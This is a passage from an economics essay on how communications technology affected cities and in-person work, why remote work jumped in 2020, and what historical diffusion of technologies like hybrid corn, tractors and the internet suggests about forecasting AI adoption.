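In their model, a city helps people make goods and come up with new ideas. When it becomes easier to manage a factory from far away, manufacturers move to places with cheaper land, and a city that depended on factories loses its main source of income. New ideas also become more profitable, because firms can turn them into products at lower cost. The people who produce ideas still gain from being near each other, so they stay in the city and their numbers grow. Better telephone service therefore lets a firm put its factory far from its managers, while making it more valuable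 for those managers to be near their bankers and designers.

The payroll figures fit this account. Manufacturing's share of all pay in Wayne County fell from 55% in 1977 to 20% in 2002. In Manhattan, it was already only 20% in 1977. By 2002, finance and insurance accounted for 40% of pay there, and professional, scientific and technical services for another 14%. Glaeser and Ponzetto offer these figures only as suggestive evidence for a theory. Other things also affected the two cities in those years, including foreign competition for Detroit's carmakers, and the figures can't separate one cause from another.

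Comparisons across countries should be more informative because they cover many more cities, but their results conflict. *The Effect of Information and Communication Technologies on Urban Structure* (Ioannides, Overman and colleagues, 2007) starts from the opposite intuition to Gaspar and Glaeser's. If people can exchange ideas remotely, a firm gains less from being in a large city and can move to a smaller one with lower rents. The paper compares the spread of telephone lines from 1980 to 2000 with how evenly each country's population was divided among its cities. More lines per person led to more even city sizes, meaning people had spread out. Cuberes cites this as possible evidence of complementarity, but it fits substitution better.

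Tranos and Ioannides later found the reverse. Using United Nations figures since 2000 for cities of at least 300,000 people, they estimate that wider use of digital technology concentrated population in the largest cities. Internet use also raised a US city's national rank by size, and faster downloads did the same for towns in England and Wales. Yet when they extended the data behind the 2007 study, they confirmed its result and found that mobile telephones and the internet also spread people out. The answer seems to depend heavily on which cities the data include. Even a settled answer would be weak evidence about meetings, since people choose cities for many other reasons.

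### Direct tests of proximity

More recent studies observe people at work. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) studied software engineers at a large American online retailer. Other engineers had to comment online on each piece of code before it went live, so the company's records show how much advice each engineer received. Some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart. When the offices closed in 2020, the teams in one building lost far more daily contact than the split teams, which had less to begin with.

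While the offices were open, engineers on single-building teams received 23.9% more comments on each program than engineers on split teams. Most of that advantage disappeared after the offices closed. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that losing proximity cut feedback by 18.3%, or about 1.5 comments per program. The whole drop was in comments from teammates. Comments from other colleagues, whose distance had changed equally for both groups, showed no such difference, so the single-building teams probably did not simply have projects that needed more advice.

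This is much better evidence than the telephone statistics that online messages complement talking in person. Engineers who could no longer talk across a desk wrote fewer online messages, when they should have written more if messages were a substitute for talking. Those who sat with their teammates had also asked 48% more follow-up questions online, but this difference disappeared when everyone went home. Being a ten-minute walk from teammates reduced feedback as much as being several states away. The study shows how a change in contact affects messages, but the forecasters needed to know how cheaper messages would affect contact.

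Working near teammates improved the quality of engineers' work. After the company asked engineers to come in three days a week, those whose teammates were in the same city became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug, relative to those on scattered teams. Such bugs occurred in about 3.5% of programs overall. Less experienced engineers gained roughly twice as much as the average. But giving advice took up senior engineers' time. Before the offices closed, senior engineers on single-building teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month than those on split teams, in a company where two a month was typical. The gap disappeared when everyone began working from home.

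A company that judged remote work by its first few months would therefore have seen output rise, but it would have taken longer to see that new staff were learning less. Emanuel and colleagues suggest this is one reason remote work was rare before the pandemic, even though it often produced good short-run results. Their sample probably shows the effect at its strongest, because the engineers were on average 29 years old and had been at the company for only 1.4 years. Proximity had no detectable effect on feedback for engineers who were neither young nor new.

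Meetings between people from different companies are harder to observe. Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, used smartphone location data to detect when workers from different Silicon Valley companies were in the same place at the same time. They then checked whether those companies cited each other's patents, a sign that knowledge had passed between them. Companies arrange meetings with people they already want to learn from, so a simple correlation would be weak evidence that meetings spread knowledge. Atkin and colleagues therefore predicted meetings between two companies from meetings between their neighbours in unrelated industries, counting only those more than five kilometres from either company. If people who work near Apple and people who work near Google often go to the same restaurants, Apple and Google staff probably run into each other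 there too.

They estimate that removing a quarter of face-to-face meetings in Silicon Valley would reduce citations between companies by about 8%, and that having a quarter of office workers work from home would reduce meetings by 17% and citations by 5.2%. Most of the meetings behind these estimates happen by chance. Phone calls are a poor replacement for such meetings because people don't call to ask for information they don't know they need. However, two phones being in the same café doesn't prove that their owners talked, and meetings may lead companies to cite one firm instead of another without adding to what anyone knows.

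Two studies in *Nature* looked at how working remotely affects new ideas. In *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (2022), Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav randomly assigned 602 people to work in pairs, either in the same room or over video, and think of creative uses for a product. Pairs in the same room came up with about 17 ideas on average, and pairs on video about 15. The video pairs were no worse at picking their best idea. An experiment with nearly 1,500 engineers at a company with offices in five countries gave similar results. In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (2023), Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu examined 20 million research papers and 4 million patents from the past half-century. Teams spread across several cities were less likely to produce work that broke with earlier research. This study was not an experiment, so the difference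 may arise partly because researchers choose distant partners for different kinds of project.

The best evidence that people can work apart without harm comes from Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (2024), by Nicholas Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang, describes a randomised trial with 1,612 of its employees. Half could work at home on Wednesdays and Fridays, and the rest came in every day. The option to work at home cut resignations by a third and had no detectable effect on performance reviews over the following two years.

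These results can be reconciled. The Trip.com employees were still in the office together three days a week, which may have been enough time for most of the advice and chance conversation, whereas engineers at the American retailer lost all of it at once. The value of meeting in person can therefore explain why few companies gave up their offices, even though Macrae had expected them to. It does less to explain why so few people worked at home even one or two days a week before 2020, which also depended on what their colleagues were doing.

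### What carries over to AI

The telephone forecasters counted the meetings that calls could replace but overlooked the relationships that cheap calls would create. Subtracting the tasks an AI system can do from the work available to people overlooks the same kind of effect. This effect may already play a part in radiology, where doctors ordered more scans because scans became faster and cheaper.

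The consultant's arithmetic also applies to AI. Suppose the lawyers at a firm draft 100 contracts a month. AI then makes drafting so cheap that clients order 250, including many for deals once too small to justify a lawyer's fee. If half of those contracts still need a lawyer, the firm's lawyers work on 125 a month, more than before. They would work on fewer than before only if less than 40% of the contracts needed a lawyer. Even if they work on more contracts, their hours could fall if AI shortens the work on each one.

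The analogy with AI is weak because a telephone only connects people, while an AI system may do the work itself. Each relationship that cheap calls create takes up the time of people at both ends, so more calls always mean more human activity of some kind. An AI system could draft a contract, negotiate changes with the other side's system and check the result, in which case extra orders would create little work for lawyers. If only 5% of contracts needed a lawyer, clients would have to order 2,000 a month to keep lawyers as busy as they were with 100.

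Telephones and video had not closed the gap between *F* and *P* in the Gaspar-Glaeser model by the 2020s, when experiments measured it. Whether AI closes it will depend on the task. Some of the functions that Storper and Venables describe may keep it open for longer, since a client may want to look a lawyer in the eye, or to have somebody to hold responsible if the contract fails. The four functions matter little for other tasks, such as checking a contract against a standard form. AI's effect on the same workers can also reverse. While an AI system's drafts still need checking, cheap drafting can bring lawyers more work. If AI later becomes reliable enough to do the checking too, their work can shrink even as the number of contracts keeps growing.

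## Why telecommuting stayed rare and then jumped in 2020

Whether it makes sense to work from home depends partly on where colleagues work. Someone who stays home while the rest of the team is in the office misses meetings and advice. Once most of the team is at home, there is less reason to travel for an hour to the office, because the meetings are on video calls anyway. This dependence on other people's choices can keep a workable technology rare for decades and then let it spread within weeks.

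### Days worked at home since 1965

*The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) combines several surveys to estimate the share of full paid working days that Americans work at home. *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) updates the series with data from a monthly online survey.

| Year | Share of full paid days worked at home |
|---|---|
| 1965 | 0.4% |
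| 1975 | 0.6% |
| 1995 | 2.2% |
| 2005 | 3.4% |
| 2019 | 7.2% |
| 2020 (peak) | 61.5% |
| June 2023 | 28% |
| July 2026 | 26% |

The peak somewhat exaggerates how much work moved home. The calculation left out people with no paid days, such as waiters whose restaurants had closed, so office staff made up a larger share of those counted. Single months are also noisy. *Work from Home Rate* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026) reports monthly figures ranging from 24.5% to 27.3% between November 2025 and March 2026.

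The 2026 update equates the lasting increase to almost 40 years of growth at the earlier pace, but that number depends on how one extends the old trend. The share would have taken about 23 years to rise from 7.2% to 26% if it had kept growing by the same percentage each year as it did from 1975 to 2019, and about 125 years if it had kept gaining the same number of percentage points each year.

Technology made the jump possible but does not explain its timing. Teams, Zoom, Dropbox and Slack did not exist in 2000, when almost no American home had broadband. By 2018, more than 70% of adults had broadband at home, and the software was available. Barrero and his co-authors therefore ask why working from home did not spread earlier and more gradually if so much of it was possible and people valued it.

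### A simplified example

Suppose a day in the office is worth *a* to a worker even if nobody else is there, because of the desk and the equipment. It is worth up to *b* more if other people are there, in proportion to the share of workers who commute, *s*. Going in costs *k*, which includes the journey and whatever the worker would have gained from a day at home. The worker commutes if

*a* + *b* × *s* > *k*

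In an imaginary large city, contact with other people is worth a lot and the commute is long, so *a* = 2, *b* = 8 and *k* = 5. In an imaginary small city, *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *k* = 1.

| Share commuting | Large city: value of going in (cost 5) | Small city: value of going in (cost 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10: go in | 5: go in |
| 50% | 6: go in | 3.5: go in |
| 25% | 4: stay home | 2.75: go in |
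| 0% | 2: stay home | 2: go in |

In the large city, everybody commuting and nobody commuting can both last, because in either case no single worker gains by switching. Economists call this *multiple equilibria*. The tipping point is (*k* − *a*) ÷ *b*, or 37.5% of workers commuting. Above that share, the rest will start commuting too, and below it, the commuters will stop. The small city has no tipping point, because going in is worth the commute even when the centre is empty.

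Suppose a lockdown cuts commuting to 10% in both cities. When it ends, a day in the office is worth 2.8 in the large city, which is less than the cost there, so nobody goes back. In the small city it is worth 2.3, which is more than the cost there, so everybody goes back. A milder shock that left half the large city's workers commuting would have had no lasting effect there, and neither would a trial by one company employing 1% of the city's workers.

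The example also shows what better technology does. Faster broadband makes a day at home more attractive, which raises *k*.

| *k* in the large city | What can last | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone commutes | None |
| 3 | Everyone or nobody commutes | 12.5% |
| 5 | Everyone or nobody commutes | 37.5% |
| 8 | Everyone or nobody commutes | 75% |
| 11 | Nobody commutes | None |

If everyone in the city starts out commuting, a count of commuters would show 100% at every value of *k* up to 10, even though the tipping point rises with *k*. As it rises, smaller shocks could empty the offices. At *k* = 1, the city would have recovered even from a complete lockdown.

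Real offices did not empty permanently, since workers differ. Suppose 60% of the large city's workers always commute, because of their jobs or their tastes, and *k* is 8 for everyone else. If everyone commutes, the office is worth 10 and the flexible workers come in. If only the 60% commute, it is worth 6.8 and the flexible workers stay home. Commuting can therefore settle at either 100% or 60%.

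### The full model

In *Remote Work and City Structure*, Monte, Porcher and Rossi-Hansberg (2025) build a model on this idea and estimate it for American cities. The model has four main parts.

- **A production externality.** People who work in the city centre are more productive when more people are there. A commuter brings this benefit to others without being paid for it, so she ignores it when deciding whether to travel. The strength of the effect is an elasticity, δ, which averages 0.067 across cities. Doubling the number of people in the centre would therefore raise a commuter's productivity by nearly 5%.
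- **A commuting cost.** It rises with distance from the centre, at a rate set by another elasticity, γ.
- **A switching cost.** Changing from commuting to remote work, or back, may mean setting up a home office, buying a car or moving house. Monte and colleagues estimate the cost at 83% of a year's earnings, because few people switched before the pandemic even when the pay was better.
- **Personal preferences.** These change over time. A worker with a new baby may want to stay at home for reasons that have nothing to do with pay.

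A remote worker in the model still comes in on two days out of five, so the share of the week spent at home, μ, is 0.6. Once Monte and colleagues drop two effects that they could not measure, a city can have multiple equilibria only if

δ > γ ÷ (2μ)

The left side is the pull of other people. The right side accounts for having to house some commuters further out as a city gains more of them. The 2 appears because the radius of a circular city grows with the square root of its population. The pull must exceed this threshold by some margin, since it also has to outweigh the value of keeping the option to work at home.

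The productivity of remote work relative to office work must also fall within a certain range. Below that range, people return even to an empty centre, as in the example with *k* = 1, and above it they stay away even from a full one.

Large cities meet these conditions more often. In cities with over a million workers, δ averages 0.078 and γ averages 0.013, so the left side of the inequality exceeds the right by about 0.067. In cities with fewer than 100,000 workers, the averages are 0.065 and 0.039, and the difference is about 0.033. Monte and colleagues find that 208 of the 278 cities with enough data could have had either high or low commuting before the pandemic.

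### Large and small cities after the lockdowns

Mobile phone location data offer a test of this. In April 2020, trips to city centres fell by about 75% on average, with little difference between large and small cities. By mid-2022, trips in the 25 largest cities (those with more than 1.5 million workers) had settled at about 60% of their January 2020 level. Trips in cities with fewer than 150,000 workers had, on average, recovered fully by early 2021. Trips settled at about 40% in New York and San Francisco and returned to normal in Madison, Wisconsin.

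The phone data end in July 2022, but house prices show that the split between small and large cities lasted longer. Homes near the centre usually cost more, and this premium shrank everywhere in the first year of the pandemic. It then recovered in small cities, but in large ones it was still well below its pre-pandemic level in late 2024.

In the model, the lockdowns pushed commuting in every city below its tipping point, if the city had one. Commuting then settled at a lower level in large cities, but small cities had no lower level to settle at. Differences in the share of workers who could do their jobs at home explain less of the split. That share was 43% in cities where trips fell by at least 40% and stayed down, compared with 34% in cities that fully recovered.

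Monte and colleagues estimated the model using only data from before the pandemic, so it could have failed this test. Cities it classed as having two possible outcomes lost about 14 percentage points more of their trips than other cities. The difference was still 8 points after adjusting for exposure, industry and size. But on its own the classification explains only 14% of the variation between cities, and it puts three quarters of them in the same group.

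Survey data fit the model less well. Barrero, Bloom and Davis found that people in the most sparsely populated parts of the country, home to a fifth of Americans, worked 25% of their days at home in 2023, close to the national average of 28% and far above the 7% of 2019. The result was similar whether they sorted workers by home or employer location. If small cities had gone back to their old ways of working, the rate there should be much lower. This may be partly because the phone data count all visits to the centre, including shopping, although Monte and colleagues found similar patterns for the work trips they could identify. Full recovery in smaller cities therefore means that people came back to the centre, not necessarily that they stopped working from home.

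### Other reasons the change lasted

A company can solve much of the coordination problem by itself. Many now ask hybrid staff to come in from Tuesday to Thursday for meetings and training, and to do work that needs concentration at home on Monday and Friday. Any employer could have done this in 2015, but few did. This suggests that employers underestimated working from home, or that it would have worked less well while their customers and suppliers were still in the office.

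*Why Working from Home Will Stick* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2021, since revised with data up to 2025) favours an explanation based on learning. The pandemic forced firms and workers to try working from home, and most found that it went better than they had expected. Employers planned more post-pandemic home days for workers who were more pleasantly surprised by their own productivity. The paper estimates that this forced experiment accounts for more than 90% of the lasting increase in working from home.

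*The Big Shift in Working Arrangements* (2025) notes that learning could raise adoption even if employers had been right about working from home on average. Firms that were too optimistic about it had probably already tried it and learned they were wrong, so a forced trial mostly corrected the firms that had been too pessimistic to try it.

Differences between similar companies support this explanation. In 2019, almost none of the American job advertisements for engineers at Honda, General Motors, Ford and Tesla allowed some remote work. In 2022, 45% of Honda's did, compared with 23% at General Motors, 8% at Ford and none at Tesla. The work and the available software were similar at all four companies, so the differences probably reflect managers' beliefs and the kind of workplace they wanted.

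But learning and coordination are hard to separate. Barrero, Bloom and Davis point out that suppliers, customers and producers all experimented at once, which gave them information that no firm could have obtained alone. The insurance company in Nilles's 1970s trial got good results and still dropped the programme.

Three other explanations are that people had already bought equipment and set up new routines, that working from home lost its stigma, and that the tools improved. In the simplified example, each of these raises *k* permanently, whereas coordination can keep people at home without changing *k*. *A new equilibrium* (Ketter, Morris and Yu, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that the temporary shock itself mattered. It compares office workers in three Australian states that had long lockdowns with similar workers in states that had fewer restrictions. Through 2023, those in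 the locked-down states worked at home 43% more, or about half a day a week, and longer lockdowns had larger effects. Learning, investment and coordination can all explain this gap, but better software can't, because workers in every state could buy the same software. Employers in the locked-down states had also reduced their office space, which made a return harder.

Better tools probably explain little of the jump. In *Spatial Implications of Telecommuting*, Delventhal and Parkhomenko (2026) calculate that remote work would have had to become 51% to 86% more productive to cause the whole increase, which would have raised the earnings of people able to work remotely by 41% to 68%. But remote workers' real wages grew only 4.4% faster than office workers' between 2019 and 2021. They think a change in preferences, which includes social norms and employers' rules as well as personal tastes,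 is more plausible. They consider coordination another possible explanation but do not model it.

Monte and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using pay data from a long-running survey that followed workers for years. Remote workers earned 18.5% less per hour than comparable office workers in 2000 and 3.1% less in 2022, but the gap barely changed between 2018 and 2022. Remote work seems to have improved steadily over two decades, without a sudden jump in 2020.

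Researchers also disagree about whether the change did any good. Monte and colleagues estimate that the average city that could have either high or low commuting is 2.3% worse off with low commuting. But Barrero and his co-authors estimate that going back to the old arrangements would make workers 2.6% worse off. Both estimates depend heavily on their models. Monte and colleagues count only one side effect of commuting, the benefit to other workers, which tends to make any fall in commuting look harmful. They also find that average wages would be 15% to 35% lower with low commuting, which ought to be obvious in pay data if it happens. Barrero and his co-authors draw on surveys of workers, who may not notice what their colleagues lose when they themselves stay at home.

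Coordination can also make the change hard to reverse. Davis (2024), in *WFH, AI, and Labor Markets*, gives the example of a five-person team whose members each work at home on a different day. Only 20% of their workdays are at home, but the whole team can never meet in person. In a March 2024 survey, 40% of work meetings had at least one remote participant. People who commute to such a meeting still spend it on a video call, which makes the commute less worthwhile. For the same reason, Monte and colleagues doubt that one company's return-to-office order can restore the old pattern in a large city.

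### Lessons for forecasters

Low adoption of a technology is weak evidence that its potential adoption is low. A forecaster who extended the 1975–2019 growth rate would have predicted that Americans would work about 11% of their days at home in 2026, less than half the actual figure. In the simplified example, everyone in both cities commutes before the lockdown, so counting commuters can't show which city is close to a large change. It is more useful to ask whether people would keep using the technology if everyone around them used it too. The San Diego survey had offered a clue about telecommuting, since far more employees wanted to work from home than did.

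Low adoption doesn't show that adoption could rise much higher, either. The small city in the example goes back to full commuting after any shock. Adoption can jump and stay high only if the technology already works reasonably well, and a lasting jump is most likely where each user's benefit depends heavily on other people using it too. Many uses of AI don't depend on other users in this way. A programmer, for example, can use an AI coding tool whether or not her colleagues do. But the benefit of software agents that negotiate contracts with other companies' agents would depend heavily on other companies using them.

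Telecommuting also shows that adoption can jump because of something that no trend in the technology predicts. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 had put the chance of a shock large enough to empty offices at 2% a year. The chance of at least one over 20 years would be about 33%. If she expected people to work 10% of their days at home without a shock and 30% with one, her average forecast would be about 17%, which is not close to either outcome. A forecast that gave both figures and the probability of each would be more useful.

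Forecasts made after the jump were much more accurate. In 2021 the original version of *Why Working from Home Will Stick* predicted that people would work 20% of full days at home after the pandemic, which proved too low. In April 2024 Davis expected the share to rise modestly from about 28% over the next five years, but by July 2026 it had fallen to 26%.

Even after the largest jump in telecommuting on record, Americans work about 74% of their paid days away from home. In the year to August 2026, 62% of full-time employees worked entirely on site, 26% had a hybrid arrangement and 12% were fully remote. People with graduate degrees worked at home more than any other education group, but in 2026 they worked elsewhere on about two thirds of their working days. By Dingel and Neiman's estimate, the share of jobs that could be done entirely at home is still about three times the share of full-time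 employees who work that way.

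## How long new technologies take to spread

Telecommuting needed a pandemic to spread widely, but most successful technologies do not. Economists have traced the spread of corn seed, tractors, telephones and hundreds of other innovations, and people who expect AI to take decades to spread often cite these histories. How well the histories apply to AI depends on what slowed those technologies, because some of the causes do not affect software.

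### The diffusion curve

The standard formula for an S-shaped diffusion curve is the logistic curve:

*Y* = *K* ÷ (1 + 9 × exp(−*b* × (*t* − *s*)))

*Y* is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by year *t*, and exp is the exponential function. The curve has three parameters. The ceiling, *K*, is the share who will ever adopt. The start, *s*, is the year when adoption reaches a tenth of that ceiling, and *b* is the speed of adoption.

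Adoption reaches 90% of the ceiling when exp(*b* × (*t* − *s*)) equals 81. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.39 ÷ *b* years. That is about 10 years at a speed of 0.44 and about 20 at half that speed. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, cite one study in which 21 innovations took 15 years on average and another in which most of 265 innovations took between 15 and 30 years. Steam locomotives took 54 years.

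Early adoption figures are a poor guide to the ceiling. While adoption is low, it grows by a nearly constant percentage each year whatever the ceiling is, so a technology with a low ceiling looks just like one with a high ceiling that started a little later. Both technologies in this table have a speed of 0.44, but one has a ceiling of 30% and starts in year 5, while the other has a ceiling of 90% and starts in year 7.5.

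| Year | Adoption with a 30% ceiling | Adoption with a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| 8 | 8.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 15% | 23% |
| 15 | 27% | 68% |
| 20 | 30% | 87% |

For six years the two curves stay within half a percentage point of each other, which is less than the error in many surveys. The only sign of the ceiling is that the growth rate falls as adoption approaches it. The growth rate is *b* × (1 − *Y* ÷ *K*), so when adoption reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the rate has fallen by only a tenth.

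Forecasts of how far a technology will spread can be wrong even with 25 years of data. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), the economist Zvi Griliches expected hybrid corn, a high-yielding seed produced by crossing inbred lines, to level off at 70% to 80% of corn acreage in the American South. He thought it had already levelled off at 30% to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas. He had chosen these ceilings by eye, and he warned that better hybrids could raise them. *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (Dixon, 1980) re-estimated the adoption curves with later data. By then, hybrids had reached nearly 100% of corn acreage almost everywhere, according to *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress* (Meyers and Rhode).

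### Why adoption is slow, then fast, then slow

People may learn about a technology from those who already use it. In a model that the economist Edwin Mansfield published in 1961, a firm becomes more likely to adopt an innovation as more of its competitors do. Adoption is fastest in the middle, because there are few users to learn from at first and few firms left to persuade at the end. The marketing scholar Frank Bass later added a constant chance of adopting without this influence, which explains the first adopters.

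In *Technology diffusion*, Stokey (2021) reviews Mansfield's evidence on 12 innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. On average, it took 7.8 years for half of the large firms in an industry to adopt an innovation, but the time ranged from less than a year to 15 years. Firms moved faster when an innovation was more profitable and when it cost less relative to their assets.

Differences in profit can also produce an S-shaped adoption curve, even when no one needs to learn about the technology. Suppose every farmer already knows all about tractors, and a tractor costs $2,000 a year to run and saves $10 an acre. It pays only on farms of more than 200 acres. If the cost falls to $1,000, it pays on farms of more than 100. If most farms are medium-sized, a steady fall in cost will bring in a few large farms, then many medium-sized ones, then the last small ones.

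Forecasts depend on why people adopt a technology. If they adopt because they learn from each other, adoption tends to continue once it has begun, and demonstrations can speed it up. If they adopt when the technology becomes profitable for them, adoption stops when the technology stops getting cheaper or better, and publicity has little effect.

### Hybrid corn

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to the adoption of hybrid seed in different parts of the United States and looked for reasons why their starts, speeds and ceilings differed. Much of the delay in starting came from seed suppliers rather than farmers, because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality and seed companies went first to the places with the most corn. Farmers in parts of Iowa were planting a tenth of their corn with hybrid seed by 1936, while those in parts of Alabama and Georgia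 did not reach that share until after 1948. Few good hybrids for the South existed before the mid-1940s.

Once farmers could buy hybrid corn seed, they switched fastest where they had most to gain. Hybrids raised yields by roughly 15% to 20% everywhere. That added 9 to 12 bushels on an acre that used to produce 60, but only 3 or 4 on an acre that used to produce 20. Farms with more acres of corn also gained more in total. In the fastest areas, hybrids went from 12% to 88% of the corn acreage in about four years.

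Learning also mattered. Griliches found that farmers doubted the new seed, and almost none used it for all their corn the first time they tried it. He argued that people notice a large gain sooner than a small one. If so, higher profits also speed up learning, which makes the effects of profit and learning hard to separate.

*Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (Sutch 2008) disputes that the early hybrids were clearly worth their price. Sutch attributes their adoption before 1937 to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture, whose secretary, Henry Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company. In his account, later adopters responded to the droughts of 1934 and 1936, and then to better varieties. Meyers and Rhode report that the price of hybrid seed also fell relative to ordinary seed, from about 3.5 times as much in the late 1930s to 1.8 times as much by the mid-1950s.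 If Sutch is right, many farmers who seemed slow to adopt hybrids were sensible to wait.

### Tractors

American farmers' slow switch to tractors is a clearer case of sensible waiting. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 26 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Earlier researchers thought farmers switched too slowly, and one estimated that twice as many Corn Belt farmers should have owned tractors in 1929 as did.

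Manuelli and Seshadri point to two factors missing from such comparisons. First, tractors kept improving. Their average price showed little trend after 1920, but an index of their quality more than doubled by 1955. Second, horses needed more labour than tractors, and labour was cheap. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950, when tractor use sped up.

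They built a model in which farmers always choose the cheapest combination of horses, tractors and workers, unhindered by ignorance, habit or lack of credit. The model closely matches the actual number of tractors from 1910 to 1960. With wages held at their 1910 level, it produces about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s, and with tractor quality held at its 1910 level, it produces far too few in every decade. The fit is close partly because they chose the model's settings to match tractor use in 1910 and 1960, and used the same history to estimate how readily farmers replaced horses. The result shows that well-informed farmers could have adopted tractors this slowly, but it doesn't rule out other causes of delay.

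Tractors also took time to become useful for more kinds of farm work. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, attributes part of the delay in their spread to the limited range of tasks that early tractors could do. A count of farms with tractors would not show this range.

### Lags between countries

A diffusion curve for one country leaves out the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival there. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn estimated this lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer ones faster. In a 2008 version of the paper, the average lag was 47 years, and the lag shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before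 the computer.

Comin and Hobijn inferred when each country began to use a technology from the shape of its later usage figures, because use tends to grow quickly at first and then more slowly. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, and they estimate that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The method often fails. In the 2008 version, they could use only 836 of 1,278 estimates, and most of the rest placed adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented.

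Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this approach to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
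| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The newest figures probably exaggerate the acceleration. Researchers can't yet observe a 40-year lag for something invented in 2009, and the average leaves out countries that have not adopted it. Comin and Hobijn also required more than ten years of data, and their data ended in 2003, so a country that first went online in 1998 could not count towards their figure for the internet. The 4G figure measures availability more than adoption, because it includes everyone within reach of a 4G network, even people without a phone that can use it.

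Solar power and electric cars are exceptions to the trend towards shorter lags, largely because it took decades to make them good and cheap enough to compete. In such cases, the length of the lag depends heavily on the starting date. Telecommuting took 47 years to become widespread counting from Nilles's first trial, but under 20 counting from when home broadband became common. AI's lag likewise depends on whether we count from the first neural networks in the 1950s or from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

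### Starting to use a technology and using it a lot

A country can adopt a technology early and still make little use of it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) examine adoption dates and intensity of use separately, using data on 25 technologies invented over the past 200 years. The gap in adoption dates between Western countries (a group that includes Japan) and the rest of the world has narrowed, but the gap in how intensively they use a technology after it arrives has widened. On average, non-Western countries use a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones, after allowing for differences in income.

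In 1820, average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in how technologies spread account for about three quarters of the increase. Late adoption was the larger factor in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use was the larger factor in the twentieth.

The logistic curve is a poor fit for intensity, which is close to what adoption surveys call depth. The curve fits the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, which can't exceed 100%. The amount of use has no such limit, since a firm with one computer can buy a hundred more. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies no longer follow a logistic curve once the measure includes intensity. A logistic curve that correctly predicts how many firms will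 use AI may therefore be little help in predicting how much work they will give it.

Fink and colleagues see signs that poorer countries are catching up with richer ones in how intensively they use the newest technologies, and even overtaking them in 4G. But this result comes entirely from mobile networks, for which the data measure coverage rather than use.

### Distance from where a technology began

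New technologies also spread unevenly within a country. Kalyani, Bloom and co-authors used patents and job advertisements to trace 29 technologies, including AI, across the United States. *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?* (Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen, 2024) describes an early version of the study, which found that patents clustered in a few "pioneer locations" and that the related jobs then spread until their share of vacancies became more alike across the country. The pioneer locations for AI were Seattle, San Jose, San Francisco, New York and Boston.

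Hunt and colleagues tested whether AI jobs grew more slowly further from AI hotspots, which they defined as local labour markets that had produced at least 1,000 AI papers and patents by 2006. They identified 31 hotspots and tracked online job advertisements in 722 local labour markets from 2007 to 2019. An extra 200 km from the nearest hotspot reduced the growth of AI's share of vacancies by 17%. AI jobs were still rare, so the effect was tiny in absolute terms. The typical area's AI share rose by 0.094 percentage points over seven years, and the extra distance reduced that rise by 0.016 percentage points.

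The reason is unclear. Travel times and time zones made no difference after accounting for distance, which counts against the idea that remote areas suffered because their researchers found it harder to meet others. State borders explained about a fifth of the effect, perhaps because Americans are reluctant to move to another state.

Employers placed these advertisements to hire people with AI skills, mostly to do research or adapt AI to new purposes. Companies could buy few ready-made AI products at the time. The evidence that distance also slowed the ordinary use of AI was mixed. An accountant can use a chatbot in a browser without an AI specialist nearby. Distance may still affect where companies build AI products and adapt them to local industries.

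### Which delays apply to AI

People can use a chatbot on a phone without first laying cables or building a factory. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopt a technology faster if they already have its predecessors. For AI, these are computers, phones and the internet. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, attribute part of AI's fast uptake to existing digital infrastructure. The decades that railways and electricity took to reach a country are therefore a poor guide to when people there will start using AI.

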